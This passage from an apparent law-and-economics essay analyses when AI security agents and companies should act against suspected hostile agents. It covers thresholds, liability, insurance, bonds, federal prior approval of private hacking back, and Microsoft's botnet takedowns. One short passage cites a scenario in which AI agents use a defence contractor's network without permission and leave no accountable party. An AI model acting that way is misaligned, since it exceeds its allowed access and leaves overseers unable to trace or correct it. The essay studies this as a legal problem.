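Kesan and Majuca were answering two law professors who had opposed hacking back. One of them, Orin Kerr, objects that victims rarely know whom to hit. A 2005 essay that he quotes on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy describes an attacker who works from computer A through B and C to reach D, so the victim at D sees an attack coming from C. Kerr also argues that if hitting back were legal, attackers would hide more carefully behind other people's machines.

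Some attackers, like the provocateurs in Baliga and colleagues' model, would even want those machines hit. Kerr calls this a "bankshot" attack and warns that two businesses tricked this way might counterattack each other repeatedly.

Liability answers part of this objection. If better disguises cut the firm's chance of hitting the hacker from 80% to 15%, a firm that must compensate third parties stops hitting back, because its threshold is 20%. But permission to hit back is then useless. Kesan and Majuca reply that anonymity also hampers the police and so increases the need for self-help. They are right about the need, but it doesn't improve the firm's chance of hitting the hacker.

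Katyal (2005), in *Community Self-Help*, accepts that hitting back isn't inherently unjust, since the law already allows self-defence without a trial. But he worries that a mistake can hurt far more bystanders online than in a physical fight. In 1997, a large accounting firm wrongly believed that an attack was imminent and shut down several routers belonging to an internet provider, cutting off many Sprint customers.

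Katyal adds that hackers who enjoy a challenge may escalate, and that everyone else would have to build stronger defences against stray counterattacks. Liability would not cover most of that spending, because people who protect themselves successfully have no injury to sue over. Poorer users, he argues, would be least able to afford the protection.

Kesan later became more cautious. In *Thinking Through Active Defense in Cyberspace*, Kesan and Hayes support keeping the ban on counterstrikes until victims can reliably identify attackers. They ask whether 85% accuracy would be enough, or whether the error rate should be 5% or less. By the formula above, 85% is enough if a mistaken strike does less than about 5.7 times as much damage as a correct one prevents. A single accuracy requirement would therefore be too strict for mild responses and too lenient for a strike that might disable a hospital.

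Glosson (2015), in *Active Defense*, would allow defenders to hack back but make them liable for damage to third parties. He describes American law as unsettled, although most authority suggests that the federal ban on unauthorised access to computers also covers counterattacks. Kerr doubts that a defendant could claim self-defence under that statute.

### When victims recover only part of the harm

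A liability rule changes the warehouse company's behaviour only to the extent that the company expects to pay. Let *s* be the share of the harm to others that the company ends up paying for. A false alarm now costs it *c* + *s*(*h* + *b*), and a justified response costs it *sb* for bystanders. Disabling the account pays when

*p*(*B* − *sb*) > (1 − *p*)(*c* + *sh* + *sb*),

and rearranging gives a private threshold of

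(*c* + *s*(*h* + *b*)) / (*B* + *c* + *sh*).

The following table applies this formula to the 10,000 encounters with the original evidence. Excess loss is everyone's combined loss minus their combined loss at the social threshold, in thousands of dollars.

| Share of harm recovered | Private threshold | False alarms | Misses | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 723 | 58 | 43,400 |
| 0.25 | 19% | 132 | 117 | 4,400 |
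| 0.5 | 30% | 59 | 139 | 900 |
| 1 | 45% | 21 | 161 | 0 |

Making defenders pay for a quarter of the harm moves the threshold only about a third of the way to 45%, but removes 90% of the excess loss. Most false alarms in this example come from harmless agents only slightly above the private threshold, so raising it modestly spares them. Imperfect liability could therefore be well worth having. The improvement might be smaller with other distributions of evidence, and these totals exclude legal fees.

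#### Why many victims recover nothing

Someone who loses access to a server may blame a technical fault and never learn that a security agent was responsible. Kesan and Majuca acknowledge that many third parties would lack the expertise to detect a strike. In their model, if half of those harmed don't sue, the 20% threshold in the earlier example falls to 10/90, or 11%.

AI agents make the culprit harder to find. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. Agents from several companies work on the task and end up using a defence contractor's network without permission. When investigators arrive, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the plan.

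Small losses discourage lawsuits, as they do with copyright notices. If the $10,000 in bystander harm falls on 500 customers, each loses only $20. American courts also generally refuse to award damages when a defendant's carelessness causes purely financial losses to people who have no contract with the defendant. A statute may lower *s* further by excusing honest mistakes, as section 512(f) does for copyright notices.

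When the defendant is abroad, the victim may have to sue in a foreign court or persuade one to enforce a judgment. Some defendants also can't pay. If a false alarm causes $70,000 in harm to others, a company with only $30,000 can cover at most 43% of it, whatever the court awards.

#### Multiplying the damages

If victims recover in one case out of four, courts could quadruple the damages in the cases that succeed. The delivery firm's loss of $60,000 would then bring an award of $240,000. The company's expected payment would again be $60,000, and its threshold would return to 45%.

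The right multiplier depends on cases that never reach court, so judges have little information to set it. If victims actually recover half the time, quadrupled damages make the company pay twice the harm on average and raise its threshold to 64%. A multiplier also has no effect on a defendant who has already run out of money. Larger awards give defendants more reason to conceal a strike and may tempt someone to provoke one.

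#### When an insurer pays

Insurance can compensate victims while leaving the threshold almost unchanged. If an insurer pays every claim and charges the same premium regardless, the company again bears only its own costs and disables accounts at 4.8%. A policy that made the company pay 20% of each claim would raise the threshold to about 16%.

American policing has had this problem for years. A review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, raises the question of how lawsuits can deter misconduct when cities pay their officers' damages and insurers reimburse the cities. John Rappaport, a law professor, studied these insurers and summarised his findings in *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016). He found that they help write departments' policies, subsidise training simulators and send auditors on patrols. Some departments dismissed officers because an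 insurer demanded it, and some towns closed their police forces after losing coverage.

Premiums also respond to claims, at least in some places. According to Law360's *When Cops Get Sued, Can Insurers Force Reforms?*, insurance rates in Madison, Wisconsin, rose 42% between 2015 and 2018, when the city paid $13 million in three lawsuits over police shootings.

Rappaport's qualitative research shows that insurers try to change how police behave, but it doesn't measure whether they reduce wrongful shootings. He also identifies limits on insurers' influence. A small town pays too little in premiums to justify close supervision and has too few claims for an insurer to judge its risk. Some small towns have policies with no deductible, so they share none of the loss. Claims over wrongful convictions may arrive many years after the misconduct, too late for the insurer to adjust the premium for the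 year it happened.

An insurer of AI security agents might do better than a police insurer in some respects. If a thousand companies run the same agent, the insurer can learn more about its errors from their combined claims than it could learn about a town's police from that town's claims. It could also demand to see the agent's threshold before offering cover. But copies of one agent can err together, so a thousand claims may arrive at once, and insurers find that kind of risk hard to cover.

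### Strict liability or negligence

Under *strict liability*, the warehouse company pays for any harm its responses cause others, however careful it was. Under *negligence*, it pays only if a reasonable company would not have responded. If courts treat any response below the 45% social threshold as unreasonable and victims recover in full, the company will use the 45% threshold under either rule.

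Both rules weaken equally when victims recover only part of the harm. If they recover only a quarter, the company will disable accounts at 19%, even if a court would call that negligent, because occasional awards cost it less than the attacks it would otherwise suffer.

Negligence and strict liability give a company different incentives to run a security agent at all. At the social threshold, the agent reduces the company's own losses by about 3,800 but total losses by only 2,000, because others still suffer some harm. If the agent costs 3,000 a year to run, a company subject only to negligence will run it, leaving society as a whole 1,000 worse off. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for the remaining harm to others, so it would switch the agent off.

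A court also has more to decide under a negligence rule. It must determine how likely hostility looked at the time and how likely it should have been before the company acted. An AI agent's logs could help with the first question. The second requires an estimate of harm to everyone affected, and a well-known legal test leaves out part of that harm. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is careless if it fails to take a precaution whose burden on it is less than the probability of an accident times the resulting harm.

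Katyal points out that this test goes wrong when the precaution hurts other people. In the warehouse example, the court would compare the $5,000 a false alarm costs the company with the $100,000 loss from an attack, so it would call the company careless for holding back at any probability above 5%. Lawsuits over missed attacks could therefore push the company towards its private threshold, while lawsuits over false alarms push it the other way.

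#### The duty to avoid looking hostile

The delivery firm could have prevented the false alarm by telling the warehouse company about its agent's new task. Suppose a message costs $100, and staying silent creates a 5% chance of a false alarm that costs $75,000 in total. Sending the message then avoids an average loss of $3,750. But a delivery firm that always receives full compensation has no selfish reason to send it.

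Courts can restore that reason by reducing damages when the victim could easily have avoided looking hostile. The reduction should apply only when the victim failed to take simple precautions, such as giving notice. Otherwise, harmless agents that work in unusual ways would have to imitate everyone else or go without compensation.

Owners of infected computers are a harder case. Katyal discusses Timothy Mullen's 2002 proposal to let people attacked by the Nimda worm run a program on the infected machines sending it. The program would have stopped the worm from restarting, whether or not the owner had knowingly spread it. Owners who neglected security updates contributed to the danger, which is a reason to reduce their compensation if the program damaged their machines, but not the compensation of anyone else it harmed. CodeGreen, a well-intended program that spread itself to repair machines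 infected by another worm, clogged numerous systems.

### When responses also protect other people

Under full liability, the company pays for all the harm its responses cause but receives nothing for the attacks it spares others. If stopping an attack saves other firms 50, the social threshold falls to 75/215, or 35%, while a fully liable company still uses 45%. Making the company pay for about 64% of the harm would bring its threshold down to the social one.

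In the 10,000 encounters, this overshoot adds only about 340 to everyone's combined losses, compared with about 38,600 if there were no liability. If stopping an attack saves others 300, full liability adds about 9,000 compared with the social threshold, while no liability adds 21,700. Once the benefit to others exceeds roughly 420 per attack stopped, full liability does more damage than none, because the company lets too many attacks through.

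Liability for mistaken warnings becomes harmful at a much lower benefit to others than liability for strikes does. When stopping an attack saves others 300, the company already warns too rarely, and making it pay the delivery firm's cost of 2 for each mistaken warning would raise its threshold for warning from 4.8% to 6.5%. A sensible rule would therefore impose liability for strikes and protect people who send warnings in good faith.

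### Mistaken self-defence in tort law

American courts usually excuse a reasonable mistake by someone who fears a physical attack. In *Courvoisier v. Raymond* (1896), a Denver jeweller had been driving rioters away from his shop at night when he shot a police officer, apparently mistaking him for a rioter. The Colorado Supreme Court overturned the officer's award because the trial judge had kept the jury from considering whether the mistake was reasonable. When a mistake is reasonable, the innocent person who was shot bears the loss, so *s* is zero for that false alarm.

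The limits on defending property are tighter. Katyal explains that the defender must first ask the other person to stop, unless asking would be futile. The defender must also reasonably believe that force is necessary and use only a reasonable amount.

Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a defender generally has no privilege to use force against someone who had a right to be there, even if the defender reasonably believed otherwise, unless that person intentionally or negligently caused the mistake. This resembles strict liability combined with a duty on the other person's part to avoid looking hostile.

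A defender who accidentally hits a bystander is generally liable only for carelessness towards that bystander. The law is stricter when someone deliberately uses another person's property to save their own. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the ship damaged the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court made the shipowner pay, even though the crew had acted sensibly. A company that knowingly shut down a hospital's server to stop an intruder would resemble the shipowner more than a defender who accidentally hits a bystander, but it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

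Under these rules, the delivery firm may have no claim unless a contract guaranteed it access, because the warehouse company disabled an account on a server it was entitled to manage. Glosson notes that defensive measures within a firm's own network are generally considered legal. Tort law is more likely to affect strikes on other people's machines than the far more common decision to cut off someone's access.

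### Who pays for an AI agent's mistake

An AI agent can't be sued in the United States, because the law treats it as property rather than a person. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that the humans involved may escape liability too. In their example, a user asks for a market report, and the agent creates other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user can say the instruction was general and lawful, and that nobody could supervise each step. The developer can say it sold a general-purpose tool.

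A plaintiff has stronger arguments when the harm comes from a security agent, because the company deployed it to block suspicious agents and a wrongful block is foreseeable. If the company also wrote a cost table that sets outsiders' losses at zero, that would be useful evidence of carelessness, although this may discourage companies from writing one. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, but the plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case.

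The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm caused by defects. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

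The delivery firm would still get nothing under the directive, because only individuals can claim. It covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of data, but excludes property and data used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so customers waiting for parcels get nothing either. If a security agent wrongly deleted someone's family photographs, that person might have a claim, but normally against the software's manufacturer rather than the company using it. A mistaken deletion doesn't by itself prove that the software was defective, since even an agent with a well-chosen threshold makes some mistakes.

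Claims against the company using the agent therefore depend mainly on national law. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove fault and causation, but withdrew it in 2025.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company for the United States, run by AI systems but owned by identifiable humans. Each of its legally recognised actions would carry a digital certificate, so a victim could trace the action to the company and sue it. The company would own the money and computing power that its AI managers need to pursue their goals, so they would have a reason to avoid actions that would make it liable for damages. But victims would again recover little from a company with few assets, unless the law also required a minimum amount of capital or a bond.

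#### War torts

The same problem is more severe with autonomous weapons. A war-crimes prosecution generally requires a person who acted with a guilty state of mind, but a weapon that selects its own targets might kill civilians without anyone intending it. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons*, therefore proposes holding states responsible for these weapons' serious violations of the laws of war, even when no individual is to blame.

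Crootof's *War Torts* (2022) extends the idea to civilian harm in armed conflict more generally, whether or not the attack was lawful. At present, a state can lawfully kill civilians in an attack on a military target if it takes feasible precautions and the expected civilian harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage, and it owes their families no compensation. Under Crootof's scheme it would have to pay, so it would count the harm to both wrongly targeted people and bystanders when deciding whether to attack.

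Families would still need to establish which state was responsible and then collect payment from a foreign government. States would also have to agree to the scheme, and those that expect to cause the most civilian harm have the least financial reason to agree.

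## What can prior approval, bonds and standards of evidence add?

A lawsuit changes a company's behaviour only if someone it has harmed notices, sues and collects. Rules set in advance don't depend on victims doing so. A government can require an official's approval or a deposit before a company strikes, and limit what the company's security agent can do. But officials must then judge risks they may understand poorly.

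### When rules set in advance do better

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compared the two approaches on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the party causing the harm can pay for it, whether that party is likely to be sued, and what each system costs to run.

Companies' knowledge of their own losses is usually a reason to prefer liability. The warehouse company, for example, knows better than any regulator what an attack on its files would cost. A rule requiring every company to be at least 30% sure before it disables an account would be too lax for the warehouse company, whose social threshold is 45%. The same rule would be far too strict for a company that would lose $1 million in an attack instead of $100,000, because its social threshold is 75/1,065, or 7%. A regulator may still know more about some things, such as which kinds of alert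 are usually wrong, if a thousand companies report their false alarms to it.

Rules set in advance do better than liability after the fact when companies can't pay for the harm they cause, or when victims rarely sue. One such rule requires a company to post a *bond*, money it sets aside and loses if it breaks its obligations. If a false alarm causes $70,000 in harm and the company has $30,000 apart from the bond, a $40,000 bond payable to victims would cover the rest.

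Liability is usually easier to administer than prior approval, because courts are needed only after someone has been harmed, whereas a reviewer has to read every request. At its private threshold, the warehouse company would ask to disable 865 accounts in 10,000 encounters. If a reviewer approved only the requests above 45%, everyone together would save about $43.4 million, or $50,000 per request, which would pay for a very careful review. But a thousand such companies would send 865,000 requests, and reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take about 120 people working full time.

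Shavell concluded that activities posing serious hazards to health or the environment should be directly constrained in important ways, while typical torts should be controlled mainly by liability. Strikes on other people's machines resemble those hazards more than ordinary account suspensions do, because a strike can do more damage than the company could pay for and its victims may never learn who was responsible.

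Liability and a minimum standard of evidence also work together, because the minimum restrains companies that have little to fear from lawsuits and liability adds caution where the harm is unusually large. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows that neither approach is always better and that using both is generally best. Suppose a false alarm costs the delivery firm $60,000 and victims recover a quarter of their losses. The warehouse company's threshold is then 19%, and a 30% minimum raises it to 30%. If the false alarm would cost $300,000, the same partial liability raises the threshold to 46% without the minimum.

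### Federal approval for private cyber operations

The United States is setting up a system of prior approval for strikes. On 12 August 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*. It directs the National Coordination Center, a federal law-enforcement body, to create a programme under which vetted private companies will be able to break into foreign criminal groups' systems to gather information, and to disrupt or destroy those systems.

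Barnes & Thornburg's *White House Authorizes Private Sector to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* explains that hacking outside the programme remains a federal crime and that there is no general right to hack back. The programme's conditions are also much stricter than those Kesan and Majuca proposed, because a victim can't decide alone that the conditions are met.

#### Approval, targets, bonds and the duty to stop

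Two directors, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must review every proposed operation, and a company may not act until both approve it in writing. The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

Companies propose the operations. They may sign commercial agreements with other firms, which give them information about threats, and with government agencies, which identify criminal groups for them. If clients pay per operation, a company will have a reason to find many targets and to make the case against each one as convincing as it can.

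The programme's operating procedures must include standard templates for identifying targets and a framework to ensure that operations target only foreign criminal groups. Part of the guidance is classified, and the published text gives no figure for how sure the directors must be.

It does settle one question of evidence. The directors will assume that a foreign group does not belong to a foreign government unless "clear intelligence" shows that it does. A group that is 60% likely to be part of a foreign intelligence service could therefore count as an ordinary criminal group. That standard is lenient, given that a mistake could lead a state to retaliate.

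The two departments may require each company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaches its contract with the government. This gives a company a reason to follow instructions, but forfeiture depends on breach rather than damage, so the company keeps its money if an approved operation wrecks an innocent firm's server without breaching the contract. The memorandum also gives nobody a right to sue under it. A flat bond of $1 million would mean little to a large contractor but could keep out the smaller companies that the programme is supposed to admit.

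A company that discovers it has gone beyond its approved operation must stop, limit the use of what it has collected and notify the government at once. The memorandum's examples of unintended targets are a US person, a computer system in the United States, and a system that a US person controls.

#### Whose harm counts

Because those are only examples, a company that strayed onto a Portuguese clinic's server would also have to stop. The rule on death and injury, which isn't limited to Americans, also gives foreigners some protection, as does a Justice Department review of operations that raise questions of international law. But the published text doesn't require the directors to weigh a foreign bystander's financial loss against the benefit of an operation.

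In the warehouse example, suppose nine tenths of the $70,000 in harm from a false alarm falls on foreigners, and an approver counts only the rest. Then *h* is 6 instead of 60, *b* is 1 instead of 10, and the approver's threshold drops from 45% to 12/111, or 11%.

An approver who works for the public should also count the benefit to other potential victims at home. If stopping an attack saves other Americans $300,000, the approver's threshold falls to 12/411, or 2.9%, which is below both the company's private threshold of 4.8% and the social threshold of 16%. An approver who counts all the domestic benefits but only the domestic harm could therefore be more willing to strike than the company. In practice, the risk of a diplomatic quarrel would raise the approver's threshold.

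If the directors face criticism only for attacks they fail to stop, they have a reason to approve hostile treatment too often, much as banks that are fined only for failing to report money launderers report too many customers.

#### Status in December 2026

The operating procedures were due on 11 October 2026. Four days later, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still laying the groundwork and that payment and protections for companies were unresolved.

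In November, President Trump removed Sean Cairncross as National Cyber Director. The holder of that office is one of two officials who will receive the programme's annual report. Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, was filling in while the nominee, Kirsten Davies, awaited Senate confirmation. The first report is due in February 2027.

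Companies can't yet tell who would pay for a mistake. The federal anti-hacking law exempts certain activities of government agencies, but according to ComplexDiscovery, it doesn't mention private parties acting under an agency's direction, and nobody has tested in court whether the exemption covers them. eSecurity Planet's *President Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Sector Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* notes that the memorandum does not expressly grant companies immunity or promise that the government will cover their losses.

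Such a promise would be hard to make. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026), written five months before the memorandum, explains that agencies generally can't offer open-ended cover without authority from Congress. They can cover "unusually hazardous" risks, but that category is normally used for work such as nuclear projects, and it is unclear how far it extends to hacking. Weinstein, Podair and Saini (2026) warn companies against relying on immunity in *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* asks whether companies will count as agents of the government, bound by the constitutional limits on searches.

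The answers will affect thresholds. A company with full immunity would bear almost none of the harm from an approved strike, so any caution would have to come from the directors. A company with no protection might not take part at all, particularly if it is large and has a lot to lose.

#### The case for and against

The government argues that criminals abroad do enormous damage that existing methods have failed to stop. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* puts American consumers' reported losses to cybercrime in 2025 at more than $20.8 billion. Private companies hold most of the world's online infrastructure, as Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) points out, so they often see attacks that the government can't. These are good reasons to think that *e*, the benefit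 to others, is large, but they don't show that companies can identify the right targets.

Nick Carr of Microsoft, quoted by eSecurity Planet, warns that attribution in criminal cases is very difficult and that people are "regularly and willingly wrong on pretty important incidents". The law firm Barnes & Thornburg shares Kerr's concern that criminals use innocent people's machines to hide their identity.

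Other critics object to any private involvement. One told Cybersecurity Dive that the work is "an essentially governmental function". Erica Lonergan, a Columbia University professor, asked in the same article whether the programme could lead to private operations against foreign states. But the programme should be compared partly with what government agencies would do by themselves. Their employees make attribution mistakes too, and the programme at least requires someone outside the company to check the target.

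The National Coordination Center's check on a proposed strike adds little unless it is independent of the company's own assessment, just as a second accusation against an agent adds little unless it is independent of the first. Under the memorandum, the Center is to automate parts of the programme where appropriate, so its software should not rely on the same model and data as the company proposing the strike.

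### Court approval for Microsoft's takedowns

A judge has no clients to please or targets to meet. In the 2010s, Microsoft repeatedly used American courts to take control of internet addresses that criminals depended on. Two of those cases show what a neutral approver can and can't catch.

#### Citadel, 2013

Citadel was malicious software that recorded what people typed, including their bank passwords. Criminals used it to run *botnets*, which are networks of infected computers under remote control. Microsoft asked a federal court in North Carolina for permission to redirect the botnets' internet addresses to its own servers. It told the court that Citadel had infected about five million people's computers and that losses exceeded half a billion dollars. The court heard the request in secret and without the defendants, whose names Microsoft didn't know, and granted it. The redirection cut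 the criminals off from more than 1,400 botnets.

Some of the addresses belonged to other defenders. Roman Hüssy, who ran the Swiss malware-tracking site abuse.ch, complained that researchers already controlled nearly a quarter of the roughly 4,000 addresses. The researchers were using these as *sinkholes*, servers that record which infected computers try to contact the criminals, so that someone can warn the owners. Microsoft's action interrupted those warnings. Hüssy also objected that Microsoft's servers changed settings on infected computers without their owners' consent, although the change restored access to antivirus websites.

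The judge could hardly have known about the sinkholes unless Microsoft mentioned them. The action probably did more good than harm, since the targets really were botnets and Microsoft could pass on warnings itself.

#### No-IP, 2014

The No-IP case went much worse. No-IP, a service run by the Nevada company Vitalwerks, gives people a fixed web address for a computer whose numerical address keeps changing. Customers use it to reach home cameras and small servers, and criminals used it to control infected machines.

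Microsoft asked a federal court in Nevada for control of 23 of No-IP's domains. It said that two families of malware used No-IP in 93% of cases, and it identified about 18,000 malicious addresses. The 93% is the share of this malware that used No-IP, not the share of No-IP's addresses that were malicious. No-IP's customers had millions of addresses, so those 18,000 were well under 1% of the total.

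Microsoft planned to block only those and let the rest through. After it took control of the domains on 30 June 2014, its servers couldn't handle the traffic, and by No-IP's account millions of innocent users lost their connections. Microsoft blamed a technical error and said it had restored service the next day, while No-IP said many customers were still cut off. Microsoft began returning the domains within days.

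The two companies settled on 9 July. Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks had not knowingly helped the criminals and said it regretted the inconvenience to customers. Vitalwerks agreed to disable the malicious addresses permanently.

Microsoft was right that criminals were using No-IP, so a higher threshold for hostility would not have prevented the outage. Microsoft misjudged *b*, the harm to bystanders, because it relied on a filter that nobody had tested under a full load.

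#### Hearing only the accuser

American courts may grant a temporary order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. Giving notice to Citadel's operators would have let them move their botnets. The reason for withholding notice was much weaker for Vitalwerks, a known company in Nevada that could have disabled the 18,000 addresses itself. Vitalwerks said Microsoft had never contacted it about those addresses. If given notice, Vitalwerks could also have told the judge how much traffic its domains carried.

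Before granting such an order, a judge should consider the balance of hardships and the public interest. In principle, these include harm to everyone affected, so the legal standard is close to the social threshold. But a judge who hears only the accuser learns about that harm from the party with the least reason to investigate it.

The rules on bonds leave a similar gap. A federal court normally requires the applicant to provide security for the costs and damages of a party later found to have been wrongfully restrained. Vitalwerks was a party, but its customers weren't, so the bond would not have covered their losses. If two million of them had each lost $5, those losses would have totaled $10 million.

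In the warehouse example, checking with the delivery firms before disabling accounts reduces losses more than raising the threshold does. Suppose the company wants to disable 865 accounts, and a reviewer first asks the firms whether the odd requests were theirs. If the firms behind nine out of ten harmless agents can prove that they were, and no attacker manages to fake such proof, only 72 false alarms remain. The company still stops all 142 of the attacks it would have stopped before. Total losses are about $12.7 million, compared with $18.0 million when the company uses the social threshold without asking anyone.

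That result ignores the damage attackers do while the reviewer waits for replies. If each of the 142 attacks did more than about $38,000 of damage in that time, using the social threshold straight away would be better.

The FBI's September 2026 strategy, summarised in Mondaq's *Declassified*, still provides for court-authorised tools to disrupt criminals' systems. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* argues against relying on courts alone, because judges probably lack the speed and technical expertise to approve effective cyber operations. The No-IP case supports the point about expertise, but faster approval would not have helped No-IP's customers.

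### How strong the evidence should be

Approvers also need a standard of evidence. In most American civil cases, the plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely true than not (a probability above 50%). Criminal convictions require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that neither standard follows from what is best for society, because both concern only how likely it is that the defendant did what is alleged.

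In his model, some people can commit harmful acts and others can do useful things that look similar. Each person compares the gain from acting with the expected penalty. If a court accepts weaker evidence, the expected penalty rises for both groups. This deters harmful acts but also *chills* useful ones, meaning that people give them up for fear of being wrongly blamed.

On the shared server, a harmless agent has a 7.4% chance of losing its account if the warehouse company uses its private threshold. A mistaken suspension costs the delivery firm $60,000, so the expected cost is about $4,400. The firm therefore will not give its agent an unusual task worth $3,000. At the social threshold, the expected cost is about $130, so the firm goes ahead. A count of false alarms leaves out the lost $3,000, because the firm never sends the agent and no suspension occurs.

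The best standard of evidence depends on how many attackers and how many legitimate users would act differently if the standard changed slightly. Suppose accepting slightly weaker evidence would deter ten more attacks, each with a total cost to society of $100,000, and discourage 200 useful tasks worth $3,000 each. The gain is $1 million and the loss is $600,000, so the court should accept the weaker evidence. If it would deter only two more attacks, the gain is $200,000 and the court should not accept it, even though the probability that a borderline agent is hostile could be the same in both cases.

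The number of mistaken findings can therefore be a misleading measure of how well a standard works. A stricter standard may even increase that number. Suppose 100 harmless agents do unusual work under a lenient standard and reviewers wrongly blame 7% of them. If a stricter standard cuts that rate to 1% but encourages 1,000 harmless agents to do such work, mistakes rise from seven to ten, although everyone may be better off. Likewise, if a system deters every attack, any findings of hostility it makes will be mistaken.

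*Deterrence vs Judicial Error* is more favourable to existing law, arguing that the common-law standard may give people the best incentives even though it doesn't minimise errors. Kaplow (2011), in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, says that results change greatly once a model includes the chilling of desirable conduct as well as deterrence. How much chilling occurs is an empirical question, and Kaplow acknowledges that the evidence needed to set a standard in practice is not readily available.

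Kaplow treats decisions about future conduct differently. An agency deciding whether to approve a drug should weigh the probability and size of the benefits and harms, much as a doctor does when choosing a treatment. A security agent that suspends an account to stop an attack in progress faces the same kind of decision, so the cost-ratio rule is a good starting point. A permanent ban for past behaviour is more like a penalty, and whoever sets the standard for it should consider how attackers and harmless agents will respond. Both considerations apply to a published policy on suspensions, because it can stop attacks in progress and also influence how agents behave.

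### Limiting how much harm a response can do

A regulator can also leave the threshold to the company and limit the response instead. Suppose the security agent can suspend an account only briefly, can't delete anything, and must tell the delivery firm why. A mistaken suspension might then cost the firm $5,000 instead of $60,000 and bystanders nothing. With *h* at 5 and *b* at 0, the social threshold is

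(5 + 5 + 0) / (100 + 5 + 5) = 10/110,

or about 9%, instead of 45%. The private threshold is still 4.8%, so most of the gap has gone.

The table compares the two responses over the same 10,000 encounters, with losses in thousands of dollars.

| Response | Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Total losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the account | private, 4.8% | 723 | 58 | 61,500 |
| Disable the account | social, 45% | 21 | 161 | 18,000 |
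| Limited suspension | private, 4.8% | 723 | 58 | 13,000 |
| Limited suspension | social, 9% | 356 | 84 | 11,900 |

A company that considers only its own losses but uses the limited suspension produces lower total losses than a perfectly public-spirited company that disables accounts. The self-interested company still causes 723 false alarms, but each does little harm, and it stops far more attacks than the other company.

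This assumes that a brief suspension is as effective at stopping an attack as disabling the account. If it prevented only half the damage, the company would raise its threshold to 9%, and total losses would be about $17.7 million, roughly the same as if it disabled accounts at the social threshold. If it prevented much less than half, the limit would do more harm than good. Attackers might also learn to wait out the suspension. Baliga and colleagues' finding that milder weapons can weaken deterrence also applies here.

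Limits on severity are easier to enforce than thresholds. An inspector can check in advance whether a security agent has permission to delete files or block an address that thousands of people share. To check a threshold, the inspector would need to know what probability of hostility the agent estimated in many uncertain cases. A limit also works when the agent's estimate is wrong.

An agent that could only suspend accounts on its own server would be no use against a botnet attacking from abroad. Prior approval makes more sense for the heavier responses that such attacks require, and those responses are also rarer.

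### When approval takes too long

On 30 November 2026, the FBI started Countershift, a 90-day campaign to help organisations defend themselves against automated attacks. MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign* reports that in some recent cases, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. On 1 December, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were using several AI-driven tools to speed up intrusions and carry out more of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks*.

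Delay makes a response less effective and harder to justify, so an approval based on the facts at the start of an attack may no longer be right when it arrives. Suppose an attack on the warehouse company does its $100,000 of damage evenly over three hours. After one hour, only about $67,000 is left to save, and the social threshold for disabling the account has risen from 45% to 57%. After two hours, the threshold is 76%. After two hours and 42 minutes, the remaining $10,000 of damage is no more than the harm that disabling the account would do to bystanders, so the company should leave the account alone even if it is certain that the agent is hostile.

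This is a serious objection to requiring approval for every suspension on a shared server. It matters less for operations against established criminal groups, which may use the same systems for months. In those cases, taking a day to check who else depends on a server would often be worthwhile, and it might have spared No-IP's customers.

For fast attacks, a company could suspend the account at once and seek approval for anything more severe. Suppose it suspends the same 865 accounts while a reviewer contacts the delivery firms, and each mistaken suspension costs the company and the firm $1,500 between them. This raises the earlier total of $12.7 million by about $1.1 million, to about $13.8 million. That is still well below the $18.0 million from using the social threshold without seeking approval. The suspension also keeps attackers from doing anything while the reviewer decides.

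Countershift's advice is compatible with this. The FBI recommends that organisations decide beforehand who can act in an emergency and be ready to cut off a hijacked account, but it also recommends that they require human approval for important decisions by AI tools.

A temporary suspension has to end unless a reviewer approves an extension. If the company can renew it every hour without review, the delivery firm may lose its account for weeks and suffer the full $60,000 in harm.

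## Can principals agree on a higher threshold without a regulator?

When two companies' agents visit each other's servers, each company's harmless agents sometimes trigger the other's security agent. Each company therefore has a selfish reason to want the other to require stronger evidence before treating an agent as hostile. The two could agree on a higher threshold without a regulator.

### Two companies that guard against each other

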